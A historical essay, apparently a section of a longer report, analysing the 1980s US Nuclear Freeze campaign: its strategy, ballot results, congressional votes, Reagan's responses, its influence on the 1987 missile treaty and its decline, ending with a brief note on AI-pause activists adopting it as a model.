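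Making the freeze mutual answered the objection that it would leave the United States weaker. Several peace groups were already calling for the United States alone to halt, which most Americans opposed. The historian Lawrence Wittner reports in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that Randall Forsberg told these groups that if they made the halt bilateral, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you".

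Opponents replied that an equal halt would be unfair if the Soviet Union was ahead. Lowenthal and Freedman (1982) found in *Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for Congress, that which side was ahead depended on what one counted. The United States had more warheads and more accurate missiles. The Soviet Union had more launchers, missiles that could carry heavier loads, and a more recently modernized force, an advantage that would matter more as the frozen weapons aged. Supporters of the freeze called this rough parity. Reagan preferred a rival proposal, under which the two sides would freeze only after cutting their forces to equal levels.

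The campaign called for a "verifiable" freeze to answer the objection that the Soviets would cheat. Lowenthal and Freedman thought the United States could readily monitor missile deployments and tests of complete missiles. Factories and component tests were much harder to monitor, so a freeze would need far more monitoring than the SALT treaties, which mostly limited launchers because launchers are easy to count. On-site inspections could have helped, but Moscow had often resisted them.

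A freeze would have been easier to verify than SALT II in one respect. SALT II allowed each side 2,250 launchers, so anyone who spotted a new missile had to know how many others there were before calling it a violation. Under a complete halt, a single new missile would be enough to show a violation.

Supporters also argued that secret cheating would gain the Soviets little. The Federation of American Scientists' *Verifying a Model Freeze* argued that each side could already destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, so a few hidden weapons would hardly matter. The United States would also respond to any cheating by resuming the arms race, which the Soviets wanted to avoid. *Freeze verification* similarly judged the risks of cheating to be mainly political. These are good reasons not to worry much about violations, but they don't show that anyone would catch them, which is what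 a voter would take "verifiable" to mean.

The freeze proposal was simple enough to counter the objection that arms control was a matter for experts. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randy Kehler* (1987), Kehler, who ran a peace center in western Massachusetts, describes how SALT II had left many local organizers unsure what to say. They didn't want to oppose a treaty that made some progress, but they feared that such limited progress would lull people into complacency. With the freeze, he could imagine asking his neighbors what they would think if both countries just stopped.

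The freeze proposal's simplicity also made it easier for people to agree without settling the details. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser and a critic of Reagan, thought the issues were far too complicated for a bilateral freeze to resolve. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, called the freeze "a false answer" in *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores*.

The freeze campaign asked for only a first step, so people who disagreed about much else could work together. The sociologist Robert Benford found peace groups divided over whether to blame the arms race on moral decline, runaway technology, the defense industry, capitalism, the rivalry between states, or one or both superpowers. Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, describe these disputes as bitter. A Quaker and a critic of capitalism could both sign the Call without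 agreeing on what caused the arms race.

Forsberg also promised that a freeze would save money. The question on New Jersey's ballot, which Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement* reprints, asked for the savings to go to human needs and tax cuts. Lowenthal and Freedman estimated that a freeze would affect at least $14.5 billion of the strategic weapons budget for 1983. Saving all of that would have covered about 14 percent of the deficit the administration expected, or 8 percent of the deficit that congressional budget analysts expected.

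### From a petition to the ballot

Forsberg and the three religious peace groups that published the Call with her asked 40 or 50 national organizations to reprint it for their local chapters. They asked local activists to take it to any group they could reach, including town councils, school boards, garden clubs and Kiwanis Clubs. By the end of 1980 they had distributed several hundred thousand copies. Supporters could sign a petition and then circulate one themselves, and volunteers eventually collected about 2.3 million signatures.

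In the autumn of 1979 Kehler heard about an amendment that Senator Mark Hatfield had proposed to SALT II, which called for a mutual halt. Massachusetts let citizens put advisory questions on the ballot if they gathered enough signatures, so in January 1980 Kehler's volunteers began collecting them. They then spent months campaigning with house meetings, rallies and television spots. Kehler thought much of the campaign's effect came from the ballot itself, because it showed people that "Your opinion counts" and gave volunteers something definite to talk about on the doorstep.

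In November, 59 percent of voters in the three state senate districts approved the question, a margin of about three to two, though Kehler later remembered it as two to one. He spent election night calling news organizations until three in the morning, and almost all of them told him it wasn't a story.

The idea spread north through friends and newsletters. In March 1981, between 15 and 18 Vermont towns and three in New Hampshire endorsed the freeze at their town meetings, the annual assemblies where residents vote on local business. That August, campaigners walked for three days from Washington, Vermont, to Moscow, Vermont. The federal government barred a Soviet embassy official from speaking at the end, which got the walk far more attention.

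Arnie Alpert organized in New Hampshire for the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker group. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Arnie Alpert* (1987), he explains that ten registered voters could put a question on a town's agenda by signing a petition. He began with a mailing list of about 1,500 people. By collecting ten signatures, a volunteer learned who agreed, who didn't, and who might do more than sign. The aim was to leave a working peace group in the town after the vote.

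People at town meetings mostly argued about local matters like dump trucks and library roofs. When Alpert told reporters that 70 or 80 New Hampshire towns would also vote on the arms race, they asked why anybody in Washington or Moscow would care. In the first week of March 1982, about 180 Vermont towns voted on the freeze, and about 160 approved it. Most of those towns had voted for Reagan. Within days, the freeze was on the network news, and Senators Edward Kennedy and Hatfield announced their freeze resolution.

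Alpert and Kehler both describe the senators as rushing to catch up with the Vermont voters. Forsberg says Kennedy and Representative Edward Markey decided to act in January, after hearing from their Massachusetts constituents. If so, the town meetings publicized a plan already under way. Her version fits the campaign's strategy for Congress, which was to have supporters write to and visit their own representatives once they were strong enough locally. By January this had produced about 20 sponsors in the House and three in the Senate. Kennedy and Markey raised those numbers to roughly 150 and 20 in two weeks.

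Marching took more effort. On June 12, 1982, during a United Nations session on disarmament, between 750,000 and a million people rallied in New York. The main banner read "Freeze and reverse the nuclear arms race". Freeze groups came from as far away as southern Indiana and Florida, though they were only part of the crowd.

That autumn about a third of the American electorate could vote on the freeze, making it the largest single-issue referendum in the country's history. Wisconsin voted first, in September, and Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections, lists its measure as the first statewide vote for a moratorium on nuclear weapons. Nine more states voted in November, as did the District of Columbia and dozens of cities and counties. Lowenthal and Freedman counted 25 wins on 28 state and local ballots that month, but Kehler recalled wins in 36 of 39 cities and counties.

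### What a local win could do

These votes had no direct power over nuclear weapons. In Massachusetts, the statewide question asked whether a state official should inform the president and Congress that the people wanted negotiations, according to the City of Somerville's *1982 Nov 2 :: State of Massachusetts :: Question 5*. Voters in some districts also decided whether to instruct their state senator to support a resolution asking the two superpowers for a freeze.

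Freeze volunteers had a more immediate goal, winning a town meeting vote, and could see whether they had reached it. At a meeting of 200 people, a volunteer who persuaded ten to switch from no to yes would raise the yes vote by five percentage points and learn that evening whether it was enough. Someone who wrote to the president would have no comparable way to see whether the letter had worked. *Scared stiff* recommended starting people with something easy, public and likely to succeed, and a town vote fits that description well.

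Nuclear weapons are also hard to see, which makes it hard to keep people's attention on them. The sociologist David Meyer contrasts them with other environmental threats, whose symptoms are closer to most people's lives. A debate among neighbors in a school hall at least gave people a set time and place to discuss nuclear weapons.

Volunteers risked mistaking a near-term success for progress on the long-term goal. Kehler said that newer activists in particular believed after each big event that they were on the verge of victory, and he admitted to some naivety himself. After the 1982 referendums, the campaign asked the White House to meet a delegation that included scientists and, as he remembered, at least one Catholic bishop and the mayor of Detroit. Weeks later, the campaign received a one-paragraph form letter thanking the delegation for supporting the president and explaining that he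 was too busy to see them.

Local wins also became harder once opponents organized. Alpert describes a Quaker colleague showing a film about the arms race in a New Hampshire church, where several people objected that the Russians always cheated. The colleague told them they had a lot in common and should get together, and they went on to found the New Hampshire Association for Freedom through Strength. It brought in speakers and films, just as the freeze groups had. The state's largest newspaper also attacked the freeze daily. At the 1983 town meetings, the freeze won only about half its votes.

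### Benford's four kinds of motive

Organizers still had to persuade people that the work was worth doing. Benford studied how nuclear disarmament activists talked about their reasons for taking part, both among themselves and with recruits. He found four kinds of reason, which he called "vocabularies of motive": severity (how terrible a nuclear war would be), urgency (how little time was left), efficacy (that acting together would work) and propriety (that acting was the right thing to do).

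Severity is also part of a fear appeal, and efficacy here is mostly collective. Urgency is close to likelihood but adds a deadline. Propriety, or duty, has no real equivalent in the psychologists' models, which mostly assume that people act to protect themselves.

Benford and Snow report that when activists stressed how severe and urgent the threat was, they felt less able to make a difference. This finding is about the activists themselves, so it doesn't settle the argument over how Helen Caldicott's speeches affected her audiences. But if warnings of doom could discourage the committed people who gave them, they could plausibly discourage newcomers who heard them.

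Urgency is especially hard to combine with a slow remedy. Suppose a freeze treaty would take five years to win. If the chance of nuclear war is 2 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one for those five years is about 90 percent. If a speaker convinces her audience that the risk is 10 percent a year, that falls to 59 percent, and the same petition drive looks much more likely to come too late. Giving up would be understandable but not logical, because the higher risk also makes the treaty more valuable.

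Activists worked around feelings of helplessness by talking more about duty. People who campaign because it is right don't need good odds of success, which helps explain why activists kept going. Duty is probably better at keeping committed people than at finding new ones, because strangers first have to accept the obligation. Forsberg asked less of strangers by offering a step that looked achievable.

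Benford's evidence is good for establishing that this conflict existed, because he studied what activists said to each other. It doesn't show how large the effect was or how many people stayed away because of it. Benford and Snow say that researchers still needed to compare how much each kind of motive affected participation.

### Who joined and who led

The campaign's national leaders had little control over its members. Forsberg wrote the proposal and organized the early meetings, and Kehler became the first employee of the national office, in St. Louis. Its first-year budget was about $40,000, mostly from a few wealthy people around Boston and New York. After the publicity of early 1982, strangers called to ask where to send checks, and new groups formed faster than the office could list them. By Forsberg's count, the number of local peace groups in the country grew from a few hundred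 to 5,000, with ten or twenty members each. Oregon's campaign won its statewide vote with four paid staff and many volunteers.

Forsberg said the campaign drew in people who had never been activists, but Alpert said many of his members in New Hampshire were active in churches or had fought the Seabrook nuclear power plant. In one rural county, most were over 60. Surveys also found that antinuclear activists were usually active in other politics. Both accounts could be right if experienced people started the groups and newcomers joined after the publicity.

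From the beginning, churches gave the campaign meeting places, ready-made networks and endorsements. The National Council of Churches, the Synagogue Council of America and most of the large Protestant denominations backed the freeze. In May 1983 the country's Catholic bishops adopted a pastoral letter on war and peace that supported bilateral, verifiable agreements to halt the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons. They chose their own wording to avoid tying themselves to a particular campaign, but Kehler and many others took the letter as an endorsement. The letter carried weight with people who would have ignored a peace group. Some religious leaders firmly opposed the freeze. Jerry Falwell, a nationally known evangelical preacher, bought full-page advertisements against the "freeze-niks" in more than 70 newspapers.

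Physicians mostly warned about the threat of nuclear war, and the freeze campaign offered a remedy. Professional bodies such as the American Nurses Association and the American Pediatric Society endorsed the freeze.

The campaign also recruited people whom skeptics might trust. Its supporters included the diplomat George Kennan and the former CIA director William Colby. In California, the physicist and Nobel laureate Owen Chamberlain signed the official argument for the ballot measure. Their support helped when Reagan said people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the movement. Kehler said investigations by the FBI and a House committee found no evidence that the KGB was involved in the campaign.

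### How deep the support went

Forsberg said the large majorities for a mutual freeze in the polls included both parties and every region. Support was lower at the ballot box, where about 10.8 million of the 18 million people who voted on a freeze question in 1982, or 60 percent, said yes. The table shows results for five states. The California figures come from UC Law San Francisco (1982) and the rest from Ballotpedia's entries on New Jersey, Oregon, Rhode Island and Arizona.

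| State | Yes | No | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 1,250,468 | 643,780 | 66% |
| Oregon | 623,089 | 387,907 | 62% |
| Rhode Island | 169,660 | 119,453 | 59% |
| California | 3,871,345 | 3,528,463 | 52% |
| Arizona | 273,146 | 331,985 | 45% |

In California, the measure would have failed if about 171,000 people, or 2.3 percent of those voting on it, had switched sides. Reagan had gone there in July to say that a freeze would leave the country open to nuclear blackmail. His opposition may have reduced support for the measure, but the result could also reflect differences between California's voters and New Jersey's. Arizona's measure would also have made the last Sunday in May "Peace Sunday", so its defeat is slightly harder to interpret.

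The polls and the votes probably differed partly because midterm voters differ from the adults pollsters reach. Voters had also heard the case against the freeze for months, while someone answering a pollster may have been thinking about it for the first time. Polls also found that most people did not want to freeze a Soviet advantage in place, so their support depended partly on who they thought was ahead, and the president was telling them it was the Soviet Union.

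Kehler drew a similar lesson from the polls on Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles in flight. He first thought the plan laughable, but surveys soon showed majorities supporting it, in some cases nearly as large as those for the freeze. He concluded that what people prefer is very different from what they will act to promote. Forsberg pointed out that the plan never had grassroots groups behind it, which suggests that support for the freeze was at least deeper.

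The number of people falls steeply as the effort increases:

| What people did | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Told pollsters they favored a mutual freeze | 77% of adults, or about 130 million |
| Voted for a freeze in 1982 | 10.8 million |
| Signed a petition | 2.3 million |
| Rallied in New York | 750,000 to 1 million |
| Collected signatures as local activists | 20,000 to 30,000 |

The second row would have been larger if a freeze question had been on everyone's ballot. Forsberg's figure for activists is a guess, but if it is about right, there was one activist for every 4,000 to 6,500 supporters of the freeze. Researchers on social movements distinguish getting people to agree from getting them to act, which Benford and Snow call "moving people from the balcony to the barricades". The freeze campaign was very good at getting agreement. It also got an unusual amount of action by the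 standards of American politics, but only from a small minority.

Many supporters also kept the issue separate from their choice of president. In Colrain, the Massachusetts town where Kehler gave his interview, he thought that both Reagan and the freeze had won by close to two to one in 1980. If two-thirds of voters chose each, at least one-third chose both, so at least half of Reagan's supporters there voted for a policy Reagan opposed. Kehler said people didn't connect the two decisions. That helped the freeze win in conservative towns, but it also meant that a politician could oppose the freeze and still expect to keep many of its voters.

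## What the freeze changed and why it faded

The freeze proposal was simple enough to explain on a doorstep, but members of Congress made it complicated. The House passed a version that supporters and opponents both called a victory, the Senate rejected the idea twice, and the United States never adopted a freeze. More than four years after the House vote, Reagan signed a treaty that went further than a freeze for one class of missile. Historians still disagree about how much the campaign contributed to the treaty.

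### The votes in Congress

In June 1982 the Senate's foreign policy committee rejected a nuclear freeze and endorsed Reagan's plan to cut warheads by a third, as the Christian Science Monitor reported in *Senate committee kills nuclear-freeze proposal* (1982). The same month, the House's foreign policy committee approved a freeze by 26 votes to 9, with seven Republicans in favor, according to the newspaper's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze*.

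On August 5 the full House voted 204 to 202 to replace its committee's text with one that put reductions first, according to the vote database Voteview (1982). If one member had switched sides, the amendment would have failed on a tie. Reagan had lobbied members in person and by telephone that day, and he wrote in his *Diary Entry* (1982), "We've just won it 204 to 202."

Democrats gained seats that November, and in March 1983 the House took up the freeze again. The debate lasted 42 hours over six days, according to Mackay's *The nuclear freeze resolution*. Republicans who could not defeat the resolution kept asking whether it would bind the president. When one member wondered whether it might be semi-binding, Henry Hyde of Illinois compared the idea to "a carnivorous vegetarian or a reflective Democrat".

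Members also kept adding amendments. By the count of Cortright (2024), in *Peace Movements and Policy*, the text grew from 16 lines to 152. Voteview's summary of the vote (1983) lists the exceptions, which included these:

- Negotiators would pursue an immediate freeze, but they would also "decide when and how" to achieve one.
- The freeze would not cover submarines.
- Until both countries ratified an agreement, the United States could go on modernizing and deploying its weapons.
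- Even under a freeze, either side could replace an old weapon with a new one of the same type.

Reagan's supporters then won an amendment, by 221 to 203, that would end the freeze if reductions did not follow within a period set by the negotiators (NZPA-Reuter, *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*). On May 4 the House passed the amended resolution by 278 to 149. Leon Panetta, a California Democrat, told his colleagues that hawks and doves alike could "interpret anything you want in this resolution". Time headlined its report "A freeze vote that wasn't". In a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1983), Reagan welcomed the amendment on reductions and fairly criticized the rest as "internally inconsistent".

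Twenty days later the House backed the Scowcroft Commission, a presidential panel that had recommended building the MX, a new long-range missile with ten warheads. Since 278 of the 435 members had just voted for the freeze, dozens must have voted for both. The resolution let them agree with the freeze supporters in their districts without giving up any weapons.

Cortright, who was active in the movement, still counts the House vote as a gain. Newspaper readers learned that the House had approved a freeze, and Reagan's hard campaign against the nonbinding resolution made it look important. Many activists were less encouraged because they had seen its wording weakened.

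The Republican-led Senate rejected the freeze on October 31, 1983, by 58 votes to 40. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1983), the Senate also signaled support for a "build-down", a plan Reagan favored in which each side would retire more than one old warhead for every new one. In October 1984 Edward Kennedy tried to attach the freeze to a bill raising the public debt limit, but lost by 55 votes to 42, according to Voteview (1984).

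### Reagan's answers to the same fear

The White House worked hard to defeat the freeze resolution, although it was nonbinding. In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Wittner draws on interviews with former officials, including Robert McFarlane, later the national security adviser. McFarlane recalled chairing a group from the CIA, the Pentagon, the State Department and other agencies. He told its members and their deputies to make at least four public appearances each within thirty days. In every city they were to reach a college audience, a drive-time radio show, a civic group and a talk show. The effort ran from spring 1982 to late spring 1983. He worried that because of the freeze, the administration would lose congressional funding for new weapons and votes in 1984.

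Reagan also changed his tone. In an April 1982 address, he said that nobody could win a nuclear war and told protesters, "I'm with you." Terry Dolan, who led a conservative political committee, complained that the peace movement had "co-opted the administration".

The following month Reagan proposed an alternative, the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START). The two sides would first cut the warheads on their ballistic missiles to equal levels, at least a third below the existing number, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). A voter who wanted fewer weapons could reasonably prefer reductions to a freeze. But both sides would keep building while they negotiated, which a freeze was meant to prevent.

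In March 1983, while the House was still debating the freeze, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative. The idea had other origins besides the freeze campaign. A Reagan official interviewed by WGBH said that the physicist Edward Teller and others had approached Reagan about missile defense before he became president. The official also said that Admiral Watkins of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Reagan early in 1983 that new technology might let the country rely on fewer nuclear weapons.

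Missile defense nevertheless competed with the freeze for frightened people's support. Reagan accepted that a nuclear attack would be catastrophic and promised a shield that would stop incoming missiles. Citizens did not have to write, march or persuade a neighbor, so their self-efficacy and political efficacy hardly mattered. They only had to believe that scientists could build the shield. Neither a shield nor a negotiated freeze existed yet, and many Americans found it easier to trust engineers than the Soviet government.

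### The case against a freeze

Reagan's main objection was that a freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage and leave Moscow with no reason to accept cuts. The columnist Charles Krauthammer attacked the antinuclear movement in the *New Republic* in 1982, arguing that deterrence had kept the superpowers from war. On this view, people horrified by nuclear weapons were campaigning against what protected them.

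This argument works well against unilateral disarmament but less well against a bilateral freeze, which would have left both arsenals, and so the threat of retaliation, in place. Krauthammer's side could answer that deterrence needs upkeep, because old weapons become unreliable or easier to destroy in a surprise attack. But some of the new weapons were also vulnerable to a surprise attack. The administration struggled for years to find a basing plan for the MX that Congress would accept, and a ten-warhead missile in a vulnerable silo threatens the other side while giving it a reason to strike first.

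Other conservatives said that the United States had already tried a freeze. *Nuclear Freeze Rehash of Rather Red Than Dead*, on the website of the activist Phyllis Schlafly, argued that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had stopped building additional strategic weapons in 1961. The number of American missiles did level off in the 1960s, but the United States then put several warheads on many of them. A one-sided halt also provides little evidence about how a mutual one would work.

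A freeze in the spring of 1983 would have kept the new American missiles out of Europe but left the Soviet SS-20s in place. The 1987 treaty removed both, which is the strongest argument against the freeze. Forsberg meant reductions to follow the freeze, but the Americans would have had less to offer in exchange for the SS-20s if they had never deployed their own missiles.

### The 1984 election

Every major Democratic candidate for president endorsed the freeze in 1984, and so did the party's platform. The freeze campaign formed a political action committee, Freeze Voter, which sent thousands of volunteers to work for the nominee, Walter Mondale, and for sympathetic candidates for Congress.

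Richard Wirthlin, who drafted Reagan's re-election plan, told Wittner that public fear of nuclear war remained "a huge vulnerability" and that as late as early August the campaign thought Mondale was within striking distance. Reagan adjusted by giving a conciliatory speech on the Soviet Union in January and another at the United Nations in September. Four days after the second speech, he received the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, at the White House. Mondale had been criticizing him for never meeting a Soviet leader.

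By November 1984, voters who feared nuclear war no longer had an obvious reason to vote against Reagan, and he won in a landslide. Kehler said that the Reagan of 1984 was "quite different" from the Reagan of 1980. The freeze campaign had helped push the president toward its position, which made it harder to use the issue to defeat him.

The freeze had won in towns that supported Reagan while voters treated the freeze and the presidency as separate choices. The endorsement of Mondale for president linked the two, so when he lost, many observers concluded that the freeze had lost too.

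### Whether *The Day After* changed Reagan

Craig argues that the events of autumn 1983, including Reagan's viewing of *The Day After*, produced a "stark reversal" in the president's rhetoric and policy. Reagan's diary, the best evidence, supports only part of this claim.

Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* at Camp David on October 10, six weeks before the broadcast. Writers usually quote the remark in his *Diary Entry* (1983) that it left him "greatly depressed", but he went on to write that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war", which had been his position before he saw the film.

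The *Diary Entry* for November 18, two days before the broadcast, supports Craig's argument even less. Reagan called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned to tell the public that "it shows why we must keep on doing what we're doing". Gizmodo concludes that he thought the film validated his policy.

The same entry does contain signs of a change, but Reagan did not connect them to the film. He wrote that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them nobody intended to. He and Shultz discussed setting up a small group of experts on the Soviet Union to open new channels to Moscow. That day he also had what he called "a most sobering experience", a briefing on the American plan for nuclear war. Craig quotes Reagan as saying that the sequence of events in the briefing paralleled the film, but that comparison comes from Reagan's 1990 memoir,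 written with hindsight, and not from the diary entry. The film did not prompt the briefing, which Reagan had requested in October 1981.

Much of the supposed reversal also came before the film. Reagan had proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles in November 1981, and in the spring of 1982 he proposed START and softened his language on nuclear war. Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist who drafted the conciliatory speech of January 1984, recalled learning when he joined the White House staff some months earlier that the president had decided it was time to negotiate. Reagan also went ahead with the Pershing missile deployment within days of the broadcast.

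The war scares of 1983 are a more plausible influence. In September Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. In November some Soviet officials apparently feared that Able Archer, a NATO exercise, was cover for a real attack. Reagan later weighed intelligence reports of this alarm and wrote that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat", according to the National Security Archive (2013). He added that he wanted to explore this face to face with Soviet leaders. Intelligence analysts were divided on how frightened the Soviets had been. Neither Reagan nor Gorbachev, then a member of the Politburo, knew of the danger during the exercise, according to a Heritage Foundation review of two books on the scare. The scare could therefore affect Reagan only through what his advisers told him afterwards.

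Seeing the film may have made Reagan more receptive to those reports, but we cannot trace any decision to it. Similarly, the film upset the viewers in Adams's polls but did not change their opinions on policy.

### How a bargaining position became a treaty

In November 1981 Reagan publicly proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its planned missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped the ones it already had. His *Diary Entry* (1981) shows that he and his advisers planned to announce this on television just before the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, visited West Germany, where protest was intense.

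Thomas Graham, a senior official at the government's arms control agency, told Wittner that the administration chose the proposal so that the talks would fail and the missiles could be deployed. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger hesitated at first because he feared the Soviets would accept. Others denied that the offer was meant to fail, but even they connected it to the protests. Richard Burt, an assistant secretary of state, joked to the British campaigner Mary Kaldor that "we got the idea from your banners", which read "No Cruise, No Pershing, No SS-20".

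Moscow did refuse. Allied governments, facing huge demonstrations, pressed Washington to look more willing to compromise, and by March 1983 Shultz had persuaded Reagan to propose equal numbers of missiles instead of none. The Soviets refused that too, and walked out of the talks that November when the first American missiles arrived. The protesters in Europe seemed to have lost.

Gorbachev revived the offer, but at first he insisted on linking a deal on European missiles to limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative, which Reagan would not accept. He dropped the link in February 1987. According to notes of a Politburo meeting, he told his colleagues that this would be "our response to the state of public opinion around the world".

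By then the Americans could not easily reject their own proposal. Shultz thought backing out would be "political dynamite". Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, admitted she had gone along with the zero option "in the hope that the Soviets would never accept". In Washington most of the opposition came from Reagan's own party. Robert Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, accused him of forcing the treaty on the allies, but Reagan signed it in December 1987.

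If Graham was right, officials borrowed a slogan from the protesters because they expected never to have to act on it, and six years later they had to honor it. The marchers of 1981 could not have predicted this, and the slogan came from Europe, not from the American freeze campaign.

### Rival explanations

George H. W. Bush gave the best-known alternative account in 1992. "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd," he said, crediting "peace through strength". Some historians, including John Lewis Gaddis, take a similar view. Others mainly credit Gorbachev, Reagan's hatred of nuclear weapons, or the protesters.

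The strongest case that the protesters influenced policy comes from events in Washington between 1982 and 1985. In December 1982 Congress withheld money to manufacture the first five MX missiles. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credited the freeze movement and wrote that no modern president had lost a vote on an important weapons program before. Members of Congress, including Al Gore and William Cohen, then made their support for the MX conditional on a more serious effort to negotiate. McFarlane explained that new weapons needed money, which needed political support, which "meant that you had to have an arms control policy worthy of the name". In 1985 Congress settled on 50 missiles instead of the 200 originally planned.

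The freeze campaign was only partly responsible for this. The original plan to move the MX missiles around 25,000 square miles of Utah and Nevada also drew opposition from ranchers, environmentalists, Native American communities and the Mormon church. SANE, an older disarmament group, and the citizens' lobby Common Cause did much of the work in Congress, but many of the people who called their representatives came from the freeze campaign.

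Wittner's evidence comes mostly from what officials remembered years later. In *How to Save the World*, Meyer is wary of this method because officials seldom admit that protest moved them. For the same reason, an admission from McFarlane or Shultz counts for more than a similar claim by an activist. Meyer prefers to look for policy changes that are hard to explain without protest. One candidate is the administration's shift from disdain for arms control in 1981 to a proposal for deep cuts in the spring of 1982, which happened while the freeze was spreading and three years before Gorbachev took power. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, who has studied several waves of American protest, also thinks these protests pushed presidents toward arms talks.

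Even Cortright, a strong believer in the movement's influence, concedes that the negotiations stayed largely deadlocked until Gorbachev arrived. Reagan signed no nuclear arms treaty in his first term. Gorbachev's part is hard to deny, because he accepted terms that earlier Soviet leaders had rejected and stopped tying a missile treaty to limits on missile defense. In an article for the History News Network, Wittner argues that the peace movement influenced Gorbachev too, on both the treaty and the Soviet halt to nuclear testing, since he met its leaders often and took some of their advice. If so, protest also contributed to the treaty through the activists who advised Gorbachev, but most freeze volunteers had no contact with him.

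Reagan's convictions explain why he was willing to go to zero when a more conventional president might have stopped at a limit. He told Gromyko in 1984 that he dreamed of a world without nuclear weapons. When Gorbachev proposed abolishing them by the end of the century, Reagan welcomed the idea over the objections of his own national security officials. Shultz had to remind his staff that the president disagreed with them. But Reagan held these convictions while he was building up the arsenal, so they cannot by themselves explain when he changed course.

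The argument from military strength is strongest for the missiles in Europe. The Soviets refused to give up their SS-20s in exchange for planned American missiles, but agreed after those missiles had arrived. The argument is weaker for long-range weapons. Shultz said that the United States "basically" couldn't deploy new land-based missiles, and that this was a reason to push hard for START. Frank Carlucci, who succeeded Weinberger as defense secretary, also said that the trouble with the MX "tended to drive the arms control process". Several former Soviet leaders, including Gorbachev, deny that American power overawed them, though they would probably be reluctant to admit it.

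These explanations mostly cover different steps. Protest probably did more than anything else to soften Reagan's language, get talks started and shrink the MX program. Gorbachev did the most to turn talks into a treaty, and the deployed missiles gave him something to gain from one. I think the freeze campaign contributed much less to the treaty than to the events of 1982 to 1985, because the allies, the European marchers and Gorbachev all had a more direct part in the treaty. Some AI campaigners now come close to saying that the freeze ended the arms race, which would credit it with all of these steps.

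### Why the campaign faded

Meyer argues that people turn to mass protest when experts and politicians who have lost an argument inside the government appeal to the public for help, as supporters of arms control did in 1981. In his account, protest declines once the government appears able to manage the problem again, whether or not it has solved it, and not simply because movements get tired. Expert allies go back to ordinary politics, and a broad coalition becomes harder to keep together behind a simple demand.

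By the end of 1984 Reagan had opened talks, rejected the idea of winning a nuclear war and met Gromyko. The arsenals were still growing, but people who had joined the campaign because he sounded reckless now had less reason to go to meetings. In fear-appeal terms, he had made war seem less likely without accepting the campaign's remedy.

The campaign had also entered national politics earlier than it wanted to. It had originally planned to organize locally for several years before going to Congress, and had warned in its strategy document that going too early would do more harm than good. Once Kennedy and others introduced resolutions, the campaign had to oversee how they represented it. Volunteers who were good at winning votes at town meetings now had to follow a dispute over whether a nonbinding text created any obligations.

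News coverage fell off quickly after 1983, according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear Freeze campaign*. A third House debate on the same idea was less newsworthy than the first, and after the election no presidential candidate was promoting it. In 1987 the campaign merged with SANE.

In *Freeze!*, the historian Henry Maar writes that Reagan's victory left the campaign "smoldering in the ashes" of Mondale's defeat. Cortright (2022), reviewing the book in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, considers this overstated. He points out that SANE and other groups kept growing, with membership peaking in 1986. In late 1985, activists collected more than a million signatures in three months for a halt to nuclear testing, nearly half as many as the freeze petition had gathered in total. Between 1985 and 1988, police arrested more than 13,000 protesters at the Nevada test site.

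Both can be right, because Maar mainly describes the Freeze Campaign as an organization and Cortright describes the wider movement. The movement had been unusual for its thousands of small local groups, which drew in people with no history of activism. Those groups faded, leaving membership organizations, lobbyists and a smaller number of very committed protesters.

The smaller movement eventually won one part of the original demand, an end to testing. In 1986 the House voted 234 to 155 to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests, but the Senate refused. In 1992 both chambers passed a nine-month halt, with an end to all testing after 1996. Bush opposed it but signed because its sponsors had attached it to a bill containing $500 million for a particle accelerator in Texas, his home state. This was ten years after the rally in New York, and few of the marchers would have thought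 of it as their victory. The United States has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since.

A volunteer who joined in 1982 would have had good reason to feel beaten by the end of 1984. The House had passed an empty resolution, the Senate had voted the freeze down twice, American missiles were arriving in Europe, and Reagan had won 49 states. The cap on the MX, the missile treaty and the end of testing were still to come. Given the evidence she had, her confidence in the campaign's response efficacy would reasonably have fallen.

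Later evidence did not always restore that confidence. In 1987 the German Green Party invited Cortright to a conference on the new missile treaty, which eliminated every missile the party had protested against. He found the Greens glum because they had failed to stop the deployment in 1983 and still thought of the whole struggle as a defeat. Cortright told them to celebrate the treaty and "claim it as our own".

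Meyer similarly advises organizers to claim victories far more modest than their demands. He says any large movement includes people who want much more than it can get, so disappointments are always easier to find than achievements. Officials make this worse by taking the credit. Volunteers see the result of their work at a town meeting the same evening, but no one announces that a petition led a president to soften a speech.

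Organizers may also exaggerate what their movement achieved in order to keep members. An accurate account would have told the Greens that they had influenced the outcome by helping to make the zero option popular, that the result was better than the one they had fought for in 1983, and that the missiles they had tried to block may have persuaded Moscow to accept the zero option. That message would have been hard to campaign on, and it might not have brought many people back to meetings.

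## How AI campaigners use the freeze as a model

Almost forty years after the Freeze Campaign merged with SANE, people who want to stop the race to build more powerful AI have adopted the campaign as a model. In *Freeze AI!*, an article for *The Nation*, Lovely (2026) called the freeze one of the century's most remarkable and overlooked mass movements and told opponents of the AI companies that they did not need to invent a new approach. The following month, protesters gathered in 50 American cities and college campuses under the slogan "Freeze AI Now".

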